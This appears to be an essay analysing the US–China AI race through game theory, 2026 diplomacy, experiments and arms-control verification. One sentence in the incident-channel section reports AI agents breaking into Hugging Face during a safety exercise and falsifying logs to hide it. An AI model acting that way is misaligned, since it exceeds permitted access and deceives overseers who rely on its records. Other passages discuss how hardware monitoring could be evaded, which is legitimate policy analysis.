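| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Predicted unsafe choices | Actual unsafe choices |
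|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance | 2% | 56% |

The names of the games need qualifying, because real players could change course during the race. Against a rival that always chose safety, a single unsafe choice was enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90 percent group, this was worth about 99 in a nine-round race, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Players therefore still had a reason to cheat a little at risks that made constant unsafe development a bad idea.

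Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose unsafe development more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the groups differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk is no longer significant.

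The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the planned regression, however, the effect of the rival's last choice was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for each player's first move. After choosing unsafe development, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. These results are hard to interpret, partly because unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the leaders tend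 to be people who take more risks.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The figure for the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Play varied widely from person to person, but most of the models kept to a few patterns.

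The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading than when last. Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

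It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model that makes such mistakes may choose safety without weighing the danger at all. These results are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave, and an even poorer guide to how governments would behave.

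### From companies to states

The human experiment is only slightly better evidence about states. Its players were individuals acting as companies, with a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision. They couldn't negotiate, consult advisers or inspect each other's work. A government has more time and information, but must also deal with generals, companies and voters who may want different things.

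The experiment also had no shared danger. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race faced no risk. If a state loses control of a superintelligent system, its rival suffers too. That shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in the RAND model, and it may lead a leader to deploy early in Stafford and colleagues' model. Players in the experiment had no reason to fear their rival's accidents, so we can't infer from their choices how states would respond to that fear.

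The tendency to answer one unsafe choice with another is the result most likely to carry over to governments, since people do much the same in other repeated games. If governments behave this way, a state that visibly cuts corners could lead its rival to follow, even if neither had been tempted to do so first. But Greece and Turkey didn't copy each other's military spending from year to year, which suggests that governments can be much slower to react than two people in an experiment.

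## Which game the United States and China appear to be playing

The United States and China are both racing, as two states would in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or an assurance game with too little trust. A state that races when it knows its rival is racing must prefer mutual racing to restraining alone (P above S). That preference rules out harmony, and it rules out chicken unless each side is still waiting for the other to give way.

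The remaining three games differ in how a state ranks mutual restraint, and its response to two kinds of offer would reveal that ranking. In the first, the rival proposes an agreement verified so thoroughly that neither side could cheat. The state then chooses between R and P, and only a state with deadlock preferences would refuse. In the second, the rival visibly stops first and leaves the state free to continue. The state then chooses between R and T, and only a state with assurance preferences would stop too.

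| Preferences | Offer of a cheat-proof agreement | Rival stops first |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Accepts | Stops too |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Accepts | Keeps racing |
| Deadlock | Refuses | Keeps racing |

Governments rarely make offers as clear as these, so outsiders have to rely heavily on what leaders say. Statements in favor of joint restraint are weak evidence. In all three games a state gains when its rival holds back, so every government has a reason to praise joint restraint, whether or not it would take part. Statements against restraint are more informative because they don't encourage the rival to hold back, although a leader may make them to please voters or to get better terms.

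### The case for deadlock

President Trump has repeatedly spoken against restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump played down the idea the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that he saw "some bad elements" and wanted to be careful.

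"Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that a state would gain by racing while its rival held back, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock. "Almost completely good" is better evidence of deadlock, because a government that expects faster progress to bring more benefit than danger would prefer racing to even a perfectly verified agreement to slow down.

Being ahead can have the same effect. Suppose the United States has a 70 percent chance of coming first if both countries race, but a joint slowdown would let China catch up and make the chances even. With the RAND values used earlier (A = 10, B = 2, c = 1), mutual racing is worth 6.6 to the United States and 3.4 to China, while mutual restraint is worth 6 to each. The United States would therefore refuse an agreement that China would welcome, even though both see the same danger.

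In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a leader has less reason to race because a pause preserves its advantage. Trump's reasoning is closer to the example. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This kind of deadlock depends on the terms of the agreement. An agreement that gave the United States a 60 percent chance of coming first would be worth 6.8 to the United States and 5.2 to China, so both would prefer it to racing.

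China's government also seemed to reject restraint in September. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes his call for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", which sounds more like a wish for progress than for a pause. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

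But in the essay, Amodei also wanted the United States to preserve its lead by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For China, slowing down on those terms would be closer to restraining itself alone than to mutual restraint. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times article what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power. And Amodei runs a company, so he can't make offers for the US government. China's reply is therefore weak evidence of whether it would prefer a more even agreement to a race.

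### Could a faster race be safer?

A government could also prefer mutual racing because it wanted peace. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do. States that can't tell a defensive programme from an offensive one tend to assume the worst. Her precedent is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. If racing brings AGI sooner, it shortens this dangerous period.

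Kreps also thinks AGI could calm relations. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how much sanctions would hurt the economy of the country imposing them. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen. She recognises that such systems could make mistakes, and that governments might trust them too much.

Her argument assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the scale of training runs. It therefore supports a fast, open race over slow, secret development. But a verified slowdown would also be open, and the checks Kreps suggests, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, would reduce uncertainty at either speed. The remaining advantage of going fast is that the uncertain period ends sooner.

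The value of shortening the uncertain period depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Suppose the period carries a 1 percent risk of war each year. Cutting it from 20 years to 10 lowers the total risk from about 18 percent to 10, which could justify some extra risk of losing control. But her fellow contributor Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is only four years away, halving the wait lowers the risk of war by about two percentage points, so a race that added three points of equally serious risk would increase the overall danger.

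Openness is also hard to achieve. Kreps calls it "a genuine prisoner's dilemma" because a state that reveals its work while its rival hides its own may end up at a disadvantage. She is somewhat encouraged by the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which endorses open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). The endorsement doesn't fit well with a pure race for advantage, since Chinese developers can download the models too. The administration may still think open-weight models are worthwhile if other countries then build on American technology.

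### What the talks of 2026 reveal

In official statements, China gives more weight to loss of control than Trump does. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the state news agency, Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called on nations in November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, though his call isn't evidence of how Washington or Beijing ranks the outcomes.

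China's statements are also what we would expect from a state that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down. In the example with unequal chances, China gains 2.6 from mutual restraint because a pause lets it catch up, so it would praise restraint even if it were tempted to cheat. Talks are better evidence than speeches because each side has to choose what to propose.

A US-China meeting on AI in Geneva stalled in 2024. The two leaders agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue before the White House did. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would discuss guardrails because the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails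 in Beijing talks* (2026). If the American willingness to talk depends on being ahead, a closer race could end it.

Semafor reported that Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The two governments share that interest, so they could agree on it without settling anything about their own race. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's account of the May summit explicitly mentioned their technological competition.

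In September, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up the channel days later. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so despite its name, the dialogue isn't specifically about systems that far exceed human abilities.

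Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two governments would use the dialogue to warn each other directly about serious incidents and to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying they would also discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". After the leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

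None of these measures would require either country to develop AI more slowly. Two states in a deadlock over the pace of development could agree to all of them, because both would want to avoid a war that started with a malfunction. The talks therefore show that the two governments see some common danger, but not that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Some supporters of the dialogue want to keep it this narrow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange on technical risks that excludes export controls and open-source policy.

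The incident channel could eventually provide stronger evidence, because using it honestly would put a state at a disadvantage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, during a safety exercise, and then falsified logs to hide what they had done.

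A warning about an accident like that would embarrass the country that sent it and reveal something about its systems' capabilities to its rival. A government that sent such warnings anyway would be giving up a little advantage for shared safety. But a government might also want restraint and still keep quiet, because it might fear that its rival would exploit the information. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive details.

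Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If McGuire is right, an agreement on the pace of AI development will be hard to reach, because the United States is reluctant to give up its lead and China is reluctant to accept second place.

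The public evidence suggests that the United States is tempted to race even if China holds back. Trump presents the race as worth winning and treats restraint mainly as a threat to the American lead. His remarks suggest a deadlock, but they don't show how the United States would respond to an agreement that protected its position. China's preferences are harder to identify, because its warnings about AI fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and its enthusiasm for development would also fit a deadlock.

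### Do the two sides misread each other?

Two states can also race because each is wrong about what the other wants. The psychologist Scott Plous called this a perceptual dilemma and thought it described the nuclear arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma did. In a perceptual dilemma, as Plous (1993) defines it in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome and see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, but each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed.

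The first two conditions make R each side's best outcome and S its worst. If each side would also rather arm alone than have both arm, these are assurance preferences. The third condition is that each side mistakenly thinks its rival would take advantage of its restraint, so it arms, and the rival sees the new weapons as proof of bad intentions.

Even a fairly small suspicion that the other will race can lead both countries to race. In the RAND model with c at 3, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back too. Suppose both countries have those payoffs, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other is tempted and will race regardless. Even if each were certain that an untempted rival would hold back, it would put the chance of restraint at only 50 percent. Both would race and get 3 instead of 6. They would avoid this only if each put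 the chance of facing a tempted rival below one in three.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed the US Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite to find out whether the superpowers were in this position. He also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the two sides perceived the payoffs differently and that neither perceived them correctly. For the 1993 article, he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted.

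Each method has a weakness. Senators had reason to tell researchers that mutual disarmament would be best, because that was the respectable answer, and official declarations have the same problem. People standing in for Soviet leaders could only guess at the leaders' views. Australian and Israeli politicians were also guessing, though they had less reason to flatter either superpower. In a separate Australian survey of parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners, respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma.

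Plous accepted that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the evidence now fitted a perceptual dilemma better. Preferences can change this way while the arms race looks the same from outside, and the right policy changes with them.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports an experiment in which people played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against a strategy that either kept to the status quo or made a series of disarmament initiatives. The status quo strategy kept players competing in both games. The initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory players are a poor guide to governments, but the result fits the payoffs. A player in a perceptual dilemma prefers mutual restraint and only needs to learn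 that the other side does too, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma can still gain by taking advantage of the other side's restraint.

For AI, the third condition is the easiest to find evidence for. Asia Times (2026) reports that when the United States sought talks in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed this to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Global Times described Amodei's call for a slowdown as a plan to contain China. Amodei warned of "grave danger" to the United States and everyone else if China took the lead. Influential people on both sides, then, believe that the other country wants to dominate.

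The first condition is harder to meet. A Chinese official who hears the American president say that whoever wins AI wins can reasonably conclude that the United States wants to win. The race would be a perceptual dilemma only if American leaders privately preferred mutual restraint and talked about victory for other reasons, in which case their own speeches would be causing the misperception. American politicians also disagree about the race. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

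It is also possible that only one side is mistaken about the other. If the United States would most like to race while China holds back, but China prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, then only the United States misjudges its rival. Correcting the American error would not end the race, because the United States would still want to race against a restrained China. A useful survey on AI would therefore ask officials in both countries to rank the four outcomes for themselves, as Lumsden's students did for Cyprus, and then to guess the other side's ranking.

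### Companies as players

The analysis so far has treated the two governments as the players, but private companies build the most advanced systems. Kreps warns that these companies often have different schedules and incentives from their governments. A rival state could see a company's release of a powerful model as government policy. The release could also undercut a promise the government had made in good faith.

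In the same collection, Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Such policies fit both an assurance game, in which a company is careful as long as its rivals are, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat to relax standards keeps the others careful. In either game, one company's lower standards could give the others a reason to lower theirs, even if no government had decided to race.

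In September 2026 the heads of several companies went further. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Amodei proposed placing independent safety evaluators inside AI companies and having the leading developers coordinate on safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the broader call for a slowdown. Their support suggests that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which would rule out deadlock among their companies. But they have only stated their support, and a company that expected to ignore a slowdown would benefit if its rivals believed one would happen.

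If companies prefer restraint but can't arrange it among themselves, a government could require it of all of them. A government that opposes regulation gives up that option and may be unable to offer restraint to another state at all. Even for the modest incident channel, both countries would first need rules that make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, according to Triolo.

A country's promise of restraint is also harder for a rival to trust when the country has several leading AI developers. Suppose a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other country will too, and it is 90 percent sure of each of that country's developers, independently of the others. With three developers, it can be 73 percent sure that all of them will comply, which is enough. With four, its confidence falls to 66 percent, just below the threshold, and it should race.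 A government with firm control over its companies avoids this problem because their decisions are not independent.

### Racing for different things

The two governments may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China cares more about wide adoption of AI, and the United States more about the most advanced models. Xi has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a framework for AI governance among developing countries. Chinese companies' models are often cheaper to use than American ones. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world.

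A country that mainly wants to use AI loses less by coming second. The matrix shows the payoffs in the RAND model if second place is worth 2 to the United States and 7 to China. First place is still worth 10 to both, and c is still 1. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 6, 8.5 | 3, 8.25 |
| United States races | 7, 6.75 | 5, 7.5 |

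The United States has prisoner's dilemma preferences, so it races whatever China does. China has assurance preferences, meaning it would rather hold back if the United States did, but it can expect the United States to race, so it races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, as it would be if both countries had prisoner's dilemma preferences. An American official watching this race could easily conclude that China wanted to win whatever the consequences.

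The example assumes that China's leaders see second place in purely economic terms. If they fear that the United States would use a lead for military or political pressure, second place is worth much less to them, and they may be tempted as well. According to Lee, both countries want to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". American limits on chip sales make that fear more reasonable for China and could push its preferences toward those of a prisoner's dilemma.

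The word "race" can also refer to several contests at once. An article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, mentioned in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, identifies five AI races between the United States and China. The two countries could be in a deadlock over the spread of useful AI, since both benefit when it spreads faster, and in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game over systems that nobody may be able to control. If so, an agreement covering only those systems might succeed where a general slowdown would fail.

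### Role-playing the race

Researchers can also study these preferences by having people act out the race. In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build what the game's designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned.

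Players usually formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. This gives some support to treating the race as a game between two states. Within the blocs, though, companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it in private. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

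Players may have used deception because they were tempted to race while others held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or may equally have used it because they expected to be deceived and wanted to protect themselves, as in an assurance game. The facilitators say that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, so they judged mutual restraint better than mutual racing. That would count against deadlock, but it is their view of how the games ended, and the players may have ranked the outcomes differently.

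Other patterns make racing alone less rewarding than it is in a model where the winner's prize is secure. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc did get ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events.

The facilitators' own preferences also changed, and they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states would remain autonomous. Such a guarantee raises the value of second place, which reduces both temptation and fear in the RAND model.

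The games can't show whether real states would race, because the designers built the race into them. The designers also wanted the games partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may have led players and facilitators to value coordination more. The findings rest on what three people remembered and thought important after running the games for nearly four years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one US party to playing one from the other. If so, their portrayals of China's leaders probably reveal little about what those leaders want.

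## What each game implies for agreements between states

An agreement that would hold in one game can collapse in another, because the obstacle to restraint differs.

| Game | Obstacle to restraint | What an agreement must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each state gains by racing against a restrained rival | Change the payoffs |
| Assurance | Each state doubts that the other will hold back | Supply confidence |
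| Chicken | Each state waits for the other to give way | Settle who yields, and keep both from committing to race |
| Deadlock | At least one state prefers mutual racing to the deal on offer | Offer better terms, or wait for beliefs to change |

### Penalties, liability and shared prizes

In the original RAND example, a state gets 7 for racing alone, 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race and 3 for holding back alone. A promise to hold back is not enough, because each state gains 1 by breaking it while the other keeps it. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would remove that temptation if inspectors caught every cheat, but it would have to exceed 2 if they caught only half. A state that expected its rival to race would still race too, unless the average penalty exceeded 2, the difference between 5 and 3.

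Liability would make a racer pay for the harm it does to others. Racing costs each state 1 in this example, so a lone racer would owe its rival 1. That payment would lower the racer's payoff to 6, no better than under mutual restraint, and raise the restrained state's from 3 to 4. In general, liability lowers both temptation and fear by c, the shared cost of racing. But after a loss of control, there might be no court left to award damages and nobody able to pay them.

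States could also agree to share the prize. If the winner gave 2 of its 10 to the loser, they would end up with 8 and 4. The gap between them would fall from 8 to 4, and the expected gain from extra speed from 2 to 1, which only just covers the danger. Any larger transfer would remove the incentive to speed up. Two equal rivals lose nothing on average by signing, since each is as likely to receive the transfer as to make it. But the winner might refuse to make the transfer, since it would no longer need to fear its rival.

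Without a higher authority to enforce penalties, states can threaten to stop cooperating if a rival cheats, as in the grim trigger strategy. This threat deters cheating only if the rival can respond before the cheater has won.

### How fast detection has to be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when such a threat is enough. The guarantees in the title come from AI chips with an extra processor, which could prove what work a chip has done or block forbidden work. In the model, two states have an agreement and either can secretly break it. Once the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. There are four quantities:

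- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if cheating is worth less than cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

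In their example, victory is worth 1.5 and the probability of doom is 10 percent. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding doom gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. Faster detection lowers the cheater's chance of winning toward 50 percent, because the rival joins the race before the cheater has built much of a lead.

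The same figures give all four payoffs, if two states that start racing together have even chances.

| Cheat's chance of winning | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.08 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 70% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | Assurance | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Assurance | 0.42 |

Faster detection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and then reduce the trust that the assurance game requires. But it can't make every agreement hold, because a state that cheats still has a 50 percent chance of winning even if it is detected instantly. If the risk of doom is 10 percent, cheating is the better choice whenever victory is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation.

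Aarne and Petrie's condition also implies that cooperation is stable at any speed of detection if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). They mistakenly give the threshold as 1/U(W). If victory is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent, but their formula gives 67. If victory is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent, but their formula gives 25, so someone relying on it could think a fragile agreement was safe.

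In the model, defeat is also no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by people to destruction by AI, which would make cheating more attractive. If defeat were worth 0.4, the agreement could hold only if a cheating state's chance of winning were about 65 percent or less.

An agreement could rely on chips that only report what they do or on chips that enforce the rules. If the chips only report, both countries keep large stocks of unrestricted computing power, and a broken agreement could very quickly turn into a dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules avoid this, but a state that found a way to unlock its own chips could race while its rival's stayed locked, which would raise its chance of winning.

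### The cost of choosing the wrong model

In an assurance game, neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so an agreement only has to raise each state's confidence in the other above its critical trust. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favour racing overlook this. If they tacitly assume a prisoner's dilemma, they will expect a rival to cheat whenever it can. They will then demand extremely reliable verification, decide that it is impossible and give up on an agreement that weaker checks could have supported.

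A state that wrongly expects its rival to race no matter what can cause a race, as in a perceptual dilemma. If the United States makes this mistake about China, it races and China races in response. When c is 3 in the RAND model, both then get 3 instead of 6.

The opposite mistake is to rely on goodwill in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 1, a state that holds back because it trusts its rival gets 3 if the rival cheats, but would have got 5 by racing. In these examples, needless suspicion lowers a state's payoff by 3 and misplaced trust lowers it by 2. A government that equates defeat with subjugation would see the loss from misplaced trust as much larger, which helps to explain why governments tend to err toward suspicion.

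A government that can't tell which game it is in could seek an agreement that works in both. Inspections backed by a large enough penalty remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game they reassure states that never meant to cheat. Such an agreement would nearly always be the best policy if inspections were harmless.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can also help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is why states seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating doesn't explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by opening its territory to inspectors.

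An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose keeping a deal is worth 10 more to a state than letting it collapse. A secret programme costs 1 a year and has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a weapon worth 50 more than the collapse, so before any punishment the programme is worth 4 a year on average. If the state loses the 10 whenever inspectors find the programme or the weapon appears, the inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance each year of finding an unfinished programme to deter cheating. If the weapon's chance of success rises to 15 percent, they need a 59 percent chance. Both figures leave out the discounting of future payoffs. When inspections that thorough would also expose the inspected state to attack, no level of access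 will satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

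In Coe and Vaynman's model, weapons are costly and only affect how two states divide a fixed total, so some agreement would always be better for both than an arms race. The two states would always reach one if inspections revealed no secrets. The model does not cover two governments in a deadlock because they want the benefits of faster AI development. They would not reach an agreement even if inspections were perfect and harmless.

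Where states do want an agreement, AI looks like an especially hard case. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe draw on their 2023 study of technologies with both military and civilian uses to ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is woven into the armed forces and the economy. Warships look different from cargo ships, so inspectors don't need to see much. Nuclear fuel plants can serve either purpose, so inspectors need close access, but a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Military and civilian AI can run on the same software, and checking it could expose algorithms and data that matter throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which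 inspects nuclear plants.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Its members might require digital watermarks or separate hardware for military systems, and share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. This could make later agreements on particular weapons possible, but it wouldn't slow a race to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the first state to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage over its rivals. If it did, they accept that the incentive to cheat might be too strong for any agreement.

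### Are large training projects easy to tell apart?

Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project is different. With current methods, it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. It would have no role in the wider economy until it succeeded. A country could also train its models away from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors would see few other secrets.

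This is a good argument that such a project would be hard to hide, but a weaker one that it would be easy to tell apart from legitimate work. Companies build similar data centres to train commercial models and serve their customers, and a satellite can't show what the chips inside are computing. Several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, so a company's next commercial model may also be the next step toward superintelligence.

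Some kinds of cheating are easier to catch when done on a large scale. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart and test one in every thousand new chips. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. With 100 tampered chips the chance would be about 10 percent, and with 10,000 it would be almost 100 percent. Secretly training a leading model would require many chips. Misusing an existing model might take only a few, and stealing one might take a single compromised device.

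Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Aarne and Petrie similarly worry that work below any fixed limit on computing power could eventually become dangerous.

Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban on building giant data centres. Checking an agreement about how existing data centres are used requires looking inside them, which brings back the problem of secrecy. Chips that reported only whether they had followed the rules could ease this problem, provided both countries trusted them. For rivals that don't trust each other's engineers, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

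### How a leader could signal restraint

Even a well-monitored agreement may not reassure a state that expects its rival to win. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses measures meant to make an American promise of restraint believable, and so prevent an attack on American AI projects. These measures could also make a rival state more willing to accept second place.

A promise of restraint proves little by itself, because an aggressive government would make the same promise and would accept large losses to be believed. Suppose such a government would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage and lose 20 in reputation by breaking its word. It could promise restraint, wait until it was too strong to stop, and still gain 80. The promise is credible only if the government would lose at least 100 by breaking it.

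*Demonstrating Restraint* compares four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Would it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks its word | If the cost is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | In the future, whatever it does | No |
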